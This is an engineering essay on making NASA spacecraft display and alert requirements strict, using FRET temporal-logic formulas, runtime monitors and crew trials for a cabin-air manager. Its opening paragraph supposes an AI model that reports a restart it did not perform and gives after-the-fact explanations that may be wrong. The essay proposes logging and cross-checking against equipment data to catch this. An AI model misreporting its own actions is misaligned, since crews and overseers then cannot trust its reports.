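Asking an assistant to explain its mistake is also a weak check. One respondent distinguished an explanation recorded while the system makes a decision from one it works out afterwards. A language model generates the later explanation as new text, which can be as wrong as its first answer. Anderson suggests short explanations during operations, with more detailed logs for later analysis. V2 10163 requires automated systems to record operational and performance data, but it does not specifically mention an assistant's conversations. A programme should also record the question, the readings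 the model received, its exact reply and every command it issued. A separate program could then compare each report with the equipment's own data and alert the crew to a mismatch, for example when the assistant reports a restart but no air is flowing.

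## Turning an English requirement into a strict one

In its one binding sentence, V2 10162 states that an automated system "shall notify the human operator of mode changes of any safety-critical operations". The sentence is meant to prevent mode confusion, but one engineer could meet it with a message on every screen, and another with a line in a log that the operator has to open. To make it strict, a programme has to answer the questions NASA leaves open.

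| Question | Answer in V2 10162 | A choice for the cabin-air manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice? | "The human operator" | All four astronauts |
| By what means? | None | A message on every screen, beside the current mode |
| How soon? | None | Within 2 seconds of the change |
| For how long? | None | At least 1 second |
| Which operations? | "Any safety-critical operations", with no list | Carbon dioxide removal and ventilation |
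| What counts as a mode change? | None | Any switch between automatic, advisory and manual |

The two-second limit is a judgement, and a programme could defend one second or five. NASA's one-second limit for showing a new state covers only changes that the crew commanded and therefore already know about. It does not apply when the manager changes its own mode.

### From fields to a formula

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is free software that turns restricted English into logical formulas. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes the five fields that an engineer fills in around the word "shall".

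| Field | What it specifies | Entry for the mode notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | The operating mode in which the rule applies | Empty, so the rule always applies |
| Condition (optional) | What triggers the rule | Upon a mode change |
| Component | What has to act | The manager |
| Timing (optional) | When the response must come | Within 2 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | The notice is on display |

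Together, the entries read: upon a mode change, the manager shall within 2 seconds display the notice.

If an engineer leaves the timing field empty, FRET defaults to "eventually". V2 10162 gives no timing, so a direct transcription would let the notice appear a month after the change. A requirement that Farrell and colleagues wrote for an aircraft engine controller also gives no timing. It covers sensor faults while the controller is following the pilot's commands, and the controller would comply if it met its control objectives at any later time.

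The formula for the mode notice is

G(change → F[0,2] notice)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,2] means "at some moment between 0 and 2 seconds from now". The whole formula means that at every moment, if the mode changes, the notice is on display at some point in the next two seconds. The notation comes from temporal logic, the branch of logic for statements about how things change over time. A program can use the formula to search a model of the manager for violations or to watch for them in flight.

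FRET's own output is longer. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, print the formula it generates for a similar rule with a 30-second limit. With the mode notice in its place, it would be

G((¬change ∧ X change) → X F[0,2] notice) ∧ (change → F[0,2] notice)

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next time step". The first part identifies the step at which "change" turns from false to true, because "upon" refers to the start of a condition. The second part covers a condition that is already true at the first step. The long and short formulas agree if "change" is true for only one step at a time.

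FRET divides time into such steps, and the programme has to decide how long they are. If the steps are one second long and a worn switch flips the manager from automatic to manual and back within half a second, both changes may fall between two steps and not appear in the model.

### Bad systems that satisfy the formula

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and logicians then call it vacuously true. A manager that never registers a mode change therefore satisfies the formula without displaying anything.

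This could happen in the earlier example, where the main computer fails and the crew has to set the fan speeds. The mode has changed from automatic to manual, but the program that should register the change has stopped. A better definition would say that the mode has changed if a different controller is commanding the fans, which the display could check independently of the manager. Likewise, a test without any mode changes can't show whether the notice works, because no notice is required.

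A restart raises a similar problem. If the manager crashes in automatic mode and restarts in advisory mode, it may have no record of the earlier mode to compare with the new one. The programme should count every start as a mode change. Such omissions are common. In a study of a robot that helps people dress, Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the requirements into six categories. In four of them, a checking program found errors that arose because the robot's initial state was not specified.

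A notice that never goes off also satisfies the formula, since it is on display within two seconds of every change. It tells the crew nothing. The programme needs a converse condition, which requires a recent change whenever the notice is on:

G(notice → O[0,5] change)

O[0,5] means "at some moment in the past five seconds". Five seconds allows a message to start two seconds after the change and stay up for a second or more. A permanent notice now breaks the rule five seconds after the last change.

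Even with both conditions, one message can satisfy the requirement for two changes. Suppose the manager switches to advisory mode at 03:00:00 and back to automatic at 03:00:01. A single message at 03:00:02 meets both deadlines. That message could also name the wrong mode, because the formula does not cover what messages contain. A stricter rule would require a separate message for each change, naming the new mode.

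### Notice before a change

In its rationale for V2 10162, NASA also asks for notice before the change. FRET has a timing option called "before", so an engineer might write that the manager shall display a warning before a scheduled change. Chakraborty and colleagues used a rule of this form to require that their dressing robot dress the person correctly before the task counts as complete. The formula FRET produced forbids completion until correct dressing has occurred, and requires nothing after that.

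That is reasonable for a task that happens once. For the manager, a warning before the mission's first scheduled change would satisfy the rule for all later ones. A warning one time step before the change would also be enough, although nobody could act on it.

A better rule is that the manager shall not make a scheduled change until the warning for that change has been displayed for ten minutes. The manager then doesn't have to predict anything. It displays the warning, waits and changes mode. The rule should cover only changes that can wait, since delaying an urgent change by ten minutes would be dangerous.

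### A rule that no system can meet

The rule now requires a separate message for each change. Each message must appear within two seconds of the change and stay on screen for at least one second. Suppose the worn switch causes four changes within 0.3 seconds and the screen can show only one message at a time.

| Change | Time of change | Message due by | Earliest possible start of message |
|---|---|---|---|
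| To manual | 0.0 s | 2.0 s | 0.0 s |
| To automatic | 0.1 s | 2.1 s | 1.0 s |
| To manual | 0.2 s | 2.2 s | 2.0 s |
| To automatic | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | 3.0 s |

The fourth message is 0.7 seconds late even if the display reacts instantly. No software can fix this, because the requirements conflict when changes come this fast. Engineers call such a set of requirements unrealisable, and FRET can search for these conflicts before anyone builds the system.

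The programme could limit the mode to at most three changes in any three seconds, which would let every message start on time. Shortening the display time to 0.75 seconds would also work for these four changes, but not for five.

The crew need to know the current mode and that something is wrong with the switch, and neither repair gives them both. "Automatic. Mode changed 4 times in 1 second" is more useful than four messages in a row, three of them out of date. To allow this message, the programme has to replace the rule of one message per change with a rule that, within two seconds of any change, the display shall show the current mode and the number of recent changes.

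Rules in different parts of a standard can also conflict. Under NASA's priority rule, the most urgent alert keeps sounding until the crew acknowledge it. Suppose a fire alarm starts at 03:00:00, and five seconds later the manager hands the fans over to the crew. The mode notice is due by 03:00:07. If the notice counts as an alert, it has to wait until somebody acknowledges the fire alarm, which might take four minutes.

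An obvious repair is to make an exception:

G((change ∧ ¬higher alert) → F[0,2] notice)

This goes too far, because a mode change during a fire alarm no longer triggers the rule, so the notice never has to appear, even after the alarm ends. It is better to treat the text beside the current mode as status information, which appears within two seconds whatever else is happening, and to delay only the sound. The programme would then need one more sentence requiring the sound within two seconds of the crew acknowledging the fire alarm.

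Chakraborty and colleagues found a conflict of this type in the requirements for their dressing robot. One rule made the robot confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Two others made it use more than one channel of communication before confirming, for instance when speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud. These rules conflict when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The researchers proposed a new wording but did not report whether it removed every conflict. The checking program also ran out of time on some groups of requirements, so finding no conflict is reassuring only if the search finished.

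### Templates from space robots

Engineers can avoid some of these mistakes by starting from a pattern, a fill-in template that comes with a formula. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, collected 116 requirements from 14 sources and translated them into FRET's restricted English. The main missions were:

- Astrobee, Int-Ball2 and SPHERES, free-flying robots on the International Space Station
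- Mars 2020, with the Perseverance rover and the Ingenuity helicopter
- BepiColombo, two Mercury orbiters that travel there together
- an inflatable module for the space station
- CubeSats, small satellites built from ten-centimetre cubes

Existing patterns for robots fitted 41 of the requirements, and variations on them fitted another 52. Most of the rest needed five new patterns. Two of these concern communication. In the first, a robot that has a connection and unsent data keeps transmitting until it has sent everything. In the second, a robot that has lost a connection keeps trying to reconnect until the connection returns:

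G(¬link → (reconnect W link))

W stands for "weak until". The robot must keep trying until the link returns, but the link does not have to return. A "strong until" would also require the link to return, which no robot could satisfy if the antenna on the other end had broken for good. The weak version suited both communication patterns because failed transmissions are normal in space.

The same choice arises with the mode notice. A sleeping crew would miss a message that lasts a second, so a programme might require the notice to stay up until somebody acknowledges it. With a strong until, the manager would break the rule if nobody ever did, although it has no control over that. A weak until avoids this problem, but it would let the manager display the notice for ever to an unconscious crew. The weak version is the right one, but it needs a second rule for what happens after, say, ten minutes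 without an answer. One of the five experts who reviewed the patterns similarly said that a robot should try to reconnect for a limited time and then do something else, such as enter a safe mode.

One requirement in the catalogue is for a blue light on Astrobee to show astronauts that its microphone is on. Etumi and colleagues translated this as a rule that the light is always on while Astrobee is recording audio. Like the first version of the mode notice, the rule lacks the converse, which is that Astrobee is recording whenever the light is on. A light that was always on would satisfy the rule, but the astronauts could not tell when they were speaking in private.

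Some of the source texts were so vague that the researchers had to work out their meaning from descriptions of the mission. The texts often left out timing, which the researchers mostly inferred. A translation can also change what a requirement is about. In the text for Perseverance's landing, the parachute opens once the craft reaches a safe velocity. The translated rule compares a distance with a safe distance and does not mention velocity, so software could satisfy it even if the parachute opened at an unsafe velocity.

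FRET also makes engineers choose between a condition that triggers a response when it begins ("upon") and one that requires the response for as long as it lasts ("whenever"). Etumi and colleagues found that having to choose made them more precise. They originally used "whenever" in the pattern for how one mission phase follows another, but changed it to "upon" after discussing it with the experts.

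Almost all the experts noticed that the new patterns did not cover errors, faults or recovery, which is when a crew most need information. A programme can therefore use the catalogue for routine behaviour but will have to write much of the rest itself. FRET can express simple deadlines such as "within 2 seconds", but it cannot yet express some variants. Etumi and colleagues mention one that lets a robot enter a forbidden zone briefly if it leaves soon enough.

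### Requirements for people and robots working together

Research on human-robot teams deals more directly with what a crew must be told. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA-STD-3001, into 21 narrow categories. When tested on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, in fields such as aviation, health care and manufacturing, the categories fitted 412.

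| Subject of the requirement | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the system | 35 | 40 |
| Reasons for its advice | 23 | 23 |
| Notice of a mode change | 10 | 6 |
| Monitoring of the person | 9 | 15 |
| Recovery from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Limits of a decision aid | 3 | 0 |

None of the six mode-change requirements in the second collection came from aerospace. Mavridou and colleagues regard the low numbers for failure, restart and handover as a real gap in how people write requirements. The counts are only suggestive, because one well-written sentence can specify more than ten vague ones, and different sources would have given different numbers. The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist. A programme could compare its draft with the 21 categories and find, for example, that the draft doesn't say what happens when a decision aid reaches its limits.

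Sorting requirements does not make them strict, and the researchers leave the formulas for later work. Chakraborty and colleagues took that step for their dressing robot, turning 146 English requirements into 117 distinct rules in FRET. This took ten weeks and included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. They split some sentences that contained several duties and merged others that had the same meaning. Splitting can also make a list longer. The aircraft engine controller that Farrell and colleagues describe began with 14 English requirements and ended with 42.

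Much of the work on the dressing robot was replacing adjectives and adverbs with numbers. "Timely" became five time steps in one rule and 30 seconds in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert chose these figures from laboratory experience. FRET could show that "timely" needed a number, but it could not determine the right one.

Translating a requirement into a formula can also lose part of its meaning. The researchers point out that a formula can be valid without being the right requirement. One requirement was for the robot to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was for it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only the second requirement. A robot that could not hear the user would never detect speech, so it would satisfy the formula vacuously while talking over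 the person it was dressing.

Probabilities are particularly common in requirements for software that learns. In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) found them in most of the requirements they collected for such software, which can behave in unforeseen ways that make detailed rules hard to write. FRET can now express probabilities, but they suit the mode notice poorly. A rule that the notice must appear "with probability at least 0.99" allows one notice in a hundred to be missing. If the missing ones all occurred when the main computer failed, the manager could comply without ever announcing its most dangerous mode change.

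### Wording that resists logic

The open questions in V2 10162 all had possible answers, but V2 10113 is harder to make strict because it requires critical data "at an appropriate level of detail". No formula can contain the word "appropriate", since whether a display is detailed enough depends on what someone is using it for. "Carbon dioxide high" may be enough for an astronaut deciding whether to leave Module B, but the colleague repairing removal unit 2 needs the airflow in litres a minute.

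The rest of the sentence is easier to make strict. The data must be in a form that requires no mental calculation, memorising or repetitive navigation. An engineer could replace "no mental calculation" with a rule that every value must appear in the unit the procedure uses. If a procedure requires the crew to act at 3 mmHg, a display in kilopascals would fail. For navigation, the rule could be that no step shall require an astronaut to change screens more than once. These rules are narrower than the original, and a display that satisfies them could still be confusing, but two inspectors would reach the same verdict.

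V2 10115, which covers "selected system parameters" that "are outside of tolerance", has a different fault. Most readers would take its binding sentence to be about measured values, but its rationale is about a person entering an unsafe setting. Either can happen without the other. Carbon dioxide can reach 3.2 mmHg when every setting is correct, and an astronaut can enter a dangerous switching level while the air is fine.

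A formula needs one trigger, so the engineer has to choose between the measured value and the attempted setting. With the measured value as the trigger, the formula doesn't require a warning about unsafe settings, and with the attempted setting, it doesn't require the manager to notify the crew when the air gets worse. The programme should write two requirements. The manager shall notify the crew within a set time when a reading leaves its limits, and it shall show the consequences of an unsafe setting before accepting it.

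The word "selected" is also ambiguous. NASA notes that operators may be able to select parameters, so the duty might cover only the values an astronaut has chosen to watch. The programme should list the values itself.

Finally, "are outside" could mean "upon" or "whenever". Suppose carbon dioxide stays at 3.2 mmHg for an hour and the time limit is two seconds. With "upon", one brief message at the start is enough. With "whenever", a notice must follow within two seconds of every moment in that hour, so the message can never disappear for more than two seconds. For carbon dioxide, the crew need the text to stay up as long as the problem lasts, but the sound should start only when the problem begins.

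### The argument against fixed rules

So far, each fault has had a repair. There is a more general argument that no amount of repair will be enough:

1. A fixed rule must name, before flight, the events that trigger a message.
2. What the crew need to know depends on how busy they are, what they already know and which fault has occurred, including faults that nobody foresaw.
3. Therefore, a fixed rule will sometimes tell the crew too much and sometimes too little.

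The first premise is hard to dispute, since a formula without a trigger either applies all the time or never.

The second has good support. A colleague in another module needs to be told that the manager is now in manual, but the astronaut who just switched it does not. In Tokadlı and Dorneich's simulated Mars station, the way of presenting reports that worked best under a light workload was slower under a heavy one. The experts who reviewed Mavridou and colleagues' taxonomy also said that background information can become urgent when the situation changes.

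But the conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone, because a rule can include workload among its conditions, for example by delaying routine notices during a spacewalk. The argument also needs the premise that no rule can include every condition that matters. This is true by definition for unforeseen faults. For workload and knowledge it is true in practice, because the manager has no sensor for what an astronaut is thinking. All five experts considered it essential to monitor the human members of a team, but thought it was difficult, especially monitoring what a person intends or understands.

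With that premise added, the argument works, but its conclusion is modest because "sometimes" could mean once a day or once in ten years. The two errors also differ in seriousness. An unnecessary line of text may take a second to read, while a missing one could lead an astronaut to press Override at the wrong moment.

The argument also doesn't show that a flexible system would do better. A manager that decided for itself which mode changes to mention would sometimes be wrong too, and its silence could mean either that the mode had not changed or that the manager had judged the change unimportant. With a fixed rule, an astronaut who knows the rule and trusts the equipment can take silence to mean that no change covered by the rule has occurred. That predictability is worth a fair number of unnecessary notices, at least for events that matter to safety.

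### Requiring a result instead of a message

One reply to the argument is to specify the result and let the designer choose the means. NASA does this for voice links. In critical communications, listeners must recognise 90 per cent of English words, as measured by a published method, but the requirement does not prescribe a microphone or a volume (V2 10091).

A similar requirement for the manager might be that, in a trial, 95 per cent of participants shall name the current mode correctly within five seconds of being asked. This needs no list of triggers, and a designer could meet it with messages, better labels or fewer modes. It also addresses what the crew know, which no rule about a display can guarantee.

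However, someone has to decide what happens in the trial. Almost any display will pass if participants have nothing to do but watch it, but few will pass if participants are repairing a pump during a fire alarm. The test's designer must therefore foresee the crew's circumstances, as the rule's writer had to before, and neither the rule nor the test will cover a fault that nobody thought of. The voice requirement works well partly because its test method already existed, whereas a programme would have to devise its own for mode awareness. Software also cannot check such a requirement during flight, as it can with a two-second deadline.

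### Letting the crew adjust the rules

If the manager can't detect how busy the crew are, the crew can tell it. NASA already requires controls for suppressing alerts. A programme could extend these controls to routine mode notices, so that a crew preparing for a spacewalk could hold the notices back for two hours.

Letting the crew adjust the messages is a good way to account for their workload and what they already know, because they are the best judges of both. The rule is still strict because engineers can write a formula for each setting. But people forget what they have turned off, and they can only adjust messages that someone designed, so adjustment doesn't help with unforeseen faults.

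The system could also adjust itself. Mavridou and colleagues quote a guideline from the US Federal Aviation Administration that automation should adapt when the user "ignores a critical amount of information". The manager would then have to detect what someone had ignored, and "critical amount" is no more precise than "appropriate level". Automatic adjustment would also give the manager another hidden mode, in which the same event produced a message one day and none the next. For safety-critical notices, a person should make the change and the display should show that it is in force.

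### Working out what each task needs

NASA uses task analysis to determine the "appropriate level of detail". Designers break a job into steps and work out what a person needs at each one. For the repair of removal unit 2, this analysis might show that the astronaut needs to know the airflow before and after moving the valve, and the time left before carbon dioxide reaches the limit. The strict requirement is then that these three values shall be on a specified screen during that step.

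Designers of fixed rules can only analyse the tasks they expect, but the crew's task often depends on the consequence of a fault and not on its cause. Carbon dioxide can rise for many reasons, including some that nobody has imagined, and in nearly every case the crew will need to know where it is rising, how fast, and how long they have. A rule triggered by rising carbon dioxide, rather than by a specific fault such as a jammed valve, covers all of these cases.

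Programmes should therefore define triggers by what the crew could lose, such as breathable air, power or control of the vehicle, and add specific causes where known. An unforeseen fault will then still produce a message if it affects something the spacecraft measures, although the stuck sensor remains an exception.

### Keeping strict rules for a critical core

The remaining reply is to accept that fixed rules cause some errors and use them only where the benefits outweigh those errors. NASA's table of alerts already does this. It fixes the siren, words and word order for a fire but makes the tone for an advisory optional.

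For the cabin-air manager, the core would include any change in who controls the air, the loss of a removal unit and the failure of the manager itself. A missing notice in any of these cases could be fatal, so the crew should accept some unnecessary notices. Changes of fan speed would stay outside the core, and the crew could choose whether to hear about them. The programme could use formulas to judge the notices inside the core and trials to judge the rest.

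This is the best of the four replies, but it depends on what the programme includes in the core. If every department adds its own equipment, the crew will get so many compulsory notices that they become nuisance alerts. If the core is too small, something important will be optional. V2 10162 sets the boundary at "safety-critical operations" without listing any, so the programme has to list them before it writes any formulas, and revise the list when conditions change. For example, fan speed belongs in the core while anyone is asleep.

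## Checking that the requirements are met

Once a programme has decided which notices belong in the critical core, it must show that the finished system delivers them. NASA accepts inspection, analysis, demonstration and test as evidence, and each can support only some claims.

| Claim about the cabin-air manager | Suitable method | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every screen has a field for the current mode | Inspection | The field shows the wrong mode |
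| The alarm is loud enough where people sleep | Measurement with a sound-level meter | Someone sleeps through it |
| A notice always follows a mode change within 2 seconds | Proof on a model | The real software differs from the model |
| The notice appeared after every mode change on this flight | Runtime monitor | Nobody read it |
| An astronaut who gets the warning starts the right repair in time | Crew trial | The real crew are more tired than the participants |

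Crew trials are expensive, so a contractor has a reason to inspect the text of a warning instead and report that the crew will understand it. A programme can prevent this by naming the verification method in the requirement.

### Measuring an alarm

V2 10056 lets engineers choose between three measurements for tones and sirens. In the simplest, the alarm must be more than 15 dBA louder than the background noise, where dBA means decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. In the other two, the alarm must be louder than the noise in at least one range of pitches, by more than 10 or 13 decibels depending on how wide the range is. An alarm could pass either of these because its pitch differs from the hum of the fans. For an alarm meant to wake people, engineers must use the dBA comparison, with the loudspeaker at its lowest volume.

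Whether an alarm passes a test depends on the test conditions. Suppose an alarm reaches 62 dBA at a sleeper's head. It passes with the fans on low, when the noise there is 45 dBA, but fails with the fans on high, when the noise is 50 dBA. The programme should therefore specify testing with the fans on high, the sleeping compartment closed and a microphone at the pillow.

It should also specify which sounding of the alarm to measure, because the first is 10 decibels quieter than the rest. An alarm that is 16 dBA above the background noise at full level is only 6 dBA above it on the first sounding.

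### Proving that a notice follows

To show that an alarm will always sound, and not just that it sounded once, engineers can check a formula, such as the one for the mode notice, against a model of the software. Hejase, Katis and Mavridou, in *Design, Formalization, and Verification of Decision Making for Intelligent Systems*, describe the steps for a team of mapping rovers. They build the rovers' decision logic in Simulink, a graphical design program, and write the requirements in FRET. Another NASA tool, CoCoSim, attaches the requirements to the model and passes both to a model checker. The model checker either proves that the model meets the requirements or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks one of them. For the manager, a counterexample might be a mode change while the display is restarting, after which the notice never appears.

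One of Hejase and colleagues' templates counts an event only after its conditions have held for a set number of time steps. This filters out flickering signals but can hide a delay. If the manager waits three seconds before registering a mode change, the proof can still hold when the notice appears five seconds after the real change. This is another reason to count a mode change from the moment a different controller takes over the fans.

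In *Verification for space robotics*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues recommend using several methods because proofs and tests miss different errors. They also propose a confidence score. For each of the four parts of a simple rover, they count how many of three methods (testing, testing in simulation and formal proof) engineers can apply. The total is 9 out of a possible 12, which they express as 75 per cent confidence. This is an early proposal, and the score reflects how many methods engineers can use more than whether they check the right things. The manager could score 100 per cent if engineers used all three methods to check that it sends messages but never checked that people read them.

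### Monitors that run during the flight

A proof completed before launch cannot show that a cable has broken since. A runtime monitor is a small program that runs alongside the system and checks a rule against what happens. For the mode notice, it would track which controller commands the fans and whether the notice is on screen, and raise an alarm if two seconds passed after a mode change without a notice.

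The monitor has only past and present data, so it can detect a missing notice only after the deadline. It can then sound a tone from a separate loudspeaker. If the rule has no deadline, the monitor can't detect a violation, because the notice could still appear.

Engineers at NASA use Copilot, an open-source tool that turns a short specification into a monitor written in the programming language C. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate it with a thermostat. The monitor averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 °C and turns it off above 21 °C. Until it has five real readings, it uses 19.5 °C for each missing one, so in a room at 16 °C it doesn't turn the heating on until the third real reading. A carbon dioxide monitor with starting values in the safe range would similarly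 be slow to detect a fault that was already there.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors warned in advance of potentially dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. This is close to the advance notice that NASA wants for crews. To show that the monitors were safe to fly, the team supplied a proof that the C code matched the specification, and randomised tests for crashes and excessive use of time or memory.

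The proof came from CopilotVerifier, which Scott and colleagues built in just under a year. While developing it, they found several bugs in Copilot itself. In one, a function returned 1 for an input of 0, when it should have returned 0. If a monitor had used that function to tell moving air from still air, it would have treated an airflow of zero as normal. Copilot's developers have fixed the bugs.

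The proof shows that the C code calls the right function at the right moment, but it doesn't cover the function itself, which users write and which would put a message on the screen. The proof also applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the C correctly into machine code, and it can't show that the specification was the right rule.

If the monitor reads the same stuck sensor as the manager, it will miss the resulting error. One remedy is to take a majority vote among three sensors. Copilot has a ready-made function for this, according to *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020). The monitor should also read the screen's output, because the manager's log records only what the manager sent.

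### Sent, displayed, noticed, understood

Suppose the manager sends the warning about removal unit 2 at 03:00. Four things have to happen before it helps anyone.

| Fact | Evidence for it | What can go wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| The manager sent the message | An entry in its log | The screen has frozen |
| The message was on display | A camera at the screen, a microphone in the cabin | Everyone is in another module |
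| Someone noticed it | The person looks up, moves or answers | They take it for last night's false alarm |
| They understood it | They can say what is wrong, or they do the right thing | They lack the tools or the time |

A manager can send and display every message while the crew miss or misread them. A contractor could argue that such a system satisfies V2 10162, because "notify" does not clearly require that the crew understand the message.

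Suppose the manager sends 99.9 per cent of warnings, and 99 per cent of those appear on the screen. The crew notice 95 per cent of the warnings that appear and understand 90 per cent of those they notice. Multiplying these figures shows that the crew understand about 85 per cent of all warnings. Perfect software and screens would raise this only to about 86 per cent. Most of the possible improvement is in how many warnings the crew notice and understand, which software tests don't measure.

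V2 10117 in NASA's standard requires the system to test its lights and loudspeakers for failure when the crew ask. This helps to show that the system can present a message, but not that someone in the next module would hear it.

Somebody might press the acknowledgement button only to stop the noise, so a press does not prove that they have understood the problem, though programmes may be tempted to treat it as proof. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, people who heard only a tone pressed the button several seconds before they reported what the problem was.

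The crew's next action is better evidence. After the warning about unit 2, the manager could check whether anyone has opened procedure 14 or moved the valve. If nobody has done either by 03:10, it should sound the warning again for all four astronauts. An astronaut may do the right thing without understanding why, but in flight keeping the air breathable matters more than understanding.

### Measuring what people understood

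NASA requires systems to provide the situation awareness needed for a task and a way to recover it if it is lost (V2 5006). The requirement sets no minimum score, but its rationale lists two ways to measure situation awareness directly.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks participants questions and compares their answers with the true state of the simulated spacecraft. For the manager, the questions might be which removal unit has no airflow, why it has none, and when the crew must begin the repair. The right answer to "why" is that nobody knows yet, so a participant who answers "the valve has jammed" has read more into the warning than it contains.

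In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness, usually after the task. This is quick and doesn't interrupt the task, but a participant who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may give a high rating.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during a pause | What people know at that moment | Facts they would simply have looked up; the questions also hint at what to watch |
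| Ratings afterwards | How well people think they understood | Confident mistakes |
| Task errors | Whether people did the right thing | Lucky guesses and misunderstandings that did no harm this time |
| Response time | How quickly people acted | Whether they acted correctly, and how long they would take if they weren't expecting an alert |

Good scenarios can reveal some of the misunderstandings that a measure would otherwise miss. If a jammed valve is the cause in every run of a trial, a participant who wrongly believes that the warning means "valve jammed" will make no errors, so the cause should be a blocked filter in half the runs. Some alerts should also be false, because otherwise participants can pass by starting a repair every time.

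### NASA's limits on errors and workload

NASA sets numerical limits on errors caused by a design, such as wrong inputs, missed steps and mistakes due to inadequate information (V2 10002).

| Type of error | Highest rate allowed | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| An error that could lead to a catastrophe | 0% | Any occurrence counts |
| Other errors, per user per task | 5% | Wrong or incomplete steps, divided by all steps |
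| Other errors, per step per task | 10% | Users who made that error, divided by all users |

A step is a single instruction in a procedure. Participants must work at the speed the task requires. Bumping a control because of fatigue does not count as a design-induced error. If an error could have led to a catastrophe, the programme must find the cause, fix it to NASA's satisfaction and repeat the task to show the error is gone.

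When a procedure is short or a trial has few participants, a single mistake can break the percentage limits. Each participant is allowed one mistake in a procedure with 20 steps, but in one with 12 steps, a single mistake is 8 per cent and exceeds the limit. For any particular step, one participant in ten may get it wrong, but one in nine is too many. The requirement sets no minimum number of participants.

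A system that fails the requirement is also quite likely to pass the trial. Suppose 20 per cent of all astronauts would get a certain step wrong, twice the limit. In a trial with ten people, there is still a 38 per cent chance that no more than one of them will get it wrong, which is within the limit.

The trial should also begin before the warning, while participants are busy or asleep. If it begins when the experimenter hands them procedure 14, nobody can miss the warning. With the earlier start, anyone who misses the warning leaves every step incomplete, which raises the error rate.

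NASA measures mental workload with the Bedford Workload Scale, on which people rate a task from 1 to 10 and lower numbers mean more spare capacity. The limit is 3 for normal tasks and 6 when a failure directly affects the task (V2 5007), as it would during the repair of unit 2. The requirement doesn't make clear whether every rating must meet the limit or only the average. If half the participants answered 3 and half answered 9, the average would be 6, which meets the limit for failures even though half the participants were overloaded. A programme should apply the limit to each person's rating.

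The system must also score an average of at least 85 out of 100 for usability (V2 10001). Participants who have trained on the system rate eight statements, such as "I felt very confident using the system". The minimum is demanding, since someone who gives the second-best answer to every statement scores only 75. But the ratings don't measure whether participants understood a message correctly, and people can feel very confident using a misleading display.

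### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect result says little if the trial is small. If people misunderstand a message with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true error rate were higher than this bound, a run of n trials without an error would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

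| Trials, all without errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten trials without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of one in four. NASA's limit of 0 per cent for potentially catastrophic errors applies to errors observed in testing, so a programme could meet it with ten such trials.

The trials also have to be independent. Six people who each respond to ten warnings provide 60 trials, but if one astronaut in five would misread the wording, there is a 26 per cent chance that none of the six would. To estimate how many people misunderstand a message, the programme has to test many people, because repeating the trial with the same few adds little.

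Testing a spacecraft's display on astronauts in a surprise emergency is difficult, because NASA has only a few dozen active astronauts, and many of them may have seen the display during its design. A particular emergency can surprise each of them only once. After that, the trial measures how well they remember it. Flights won't provide enough data either, since a serious emergency may happen once in many missions or never.

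A programme can widen the test group by recruiting people who resemble astronauts in age, education and training. Their responses are reasonable evidence of whether a sentence is clear, but weaker evidence of how a crew would handle a long repair, where the trials of Daphne suggest that practice matters more.

In a simulator, a crew can face rare events often, such as a double failure one day and a stuck sensor the next. Engineers can also repeat an event exactly and pause it to ask questions. However, people in a simulator usually know that something is about to go wrong.

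Analogue habitats, where crews live in isolation for weeks, can restore some of the surprise, because an alarm on the thirtieth night reaches people who are tired, bored and used to nothing happening. But few people can take part. Even if all 16 people who worked alone with Daphne in HERA had understood a warning, the upper bound on the error rate would have been 17 per cent. Neither simulators nor these habitats reproduce long periods of weightlessness or real danger.

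### A test plan for the manager's messages

Not every message needs to be tested with 59 people. NASA requires a human error analysis, which examines each task for possible mistakes and their consequences (V2 3102). NASA recommends starting with those that could be catastrophic. In that order, the manager's warning about unit 2 would come near the top and its notices about fan speed near the bottom. The plan below is for that warning.

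| Stage | What the team does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Compares the text with procedure 14 and the label on the unit | Same names throughout; level, location, action and deadline present |
| Proof | Checks the alert logic against a model | The search finishes without a counterexample |
| Equipment test | Blocks the airflow in a real unit and records screens and loudspeakers | Text on every screen within 2 seconds; alarm more than 15 dBA above the noise in every sleeping compartment |
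| Comprehension trial | Shows the warning to 59 astronaut-like people who are busy with another task | Nobody goes to the wrong module, assumes a cause or misses the deadline |
| Simulator trial | Has astronauts respond from sleep, with different causes and some false alarms | NASA's error limits; workload of 6 or less for each person |
| Habitat trial | Triggers the fault without notice, weeks into a stay | The crew begin the repair within 20 minutes |
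| Flight | Runs a monitor and reviews every alert afterwards | No missing or late warnings |

The two-second limit for text is also a judgement. The equipment test should start with a real loss of airflow, because typing a false value into the software would not test the sensor or its cable.

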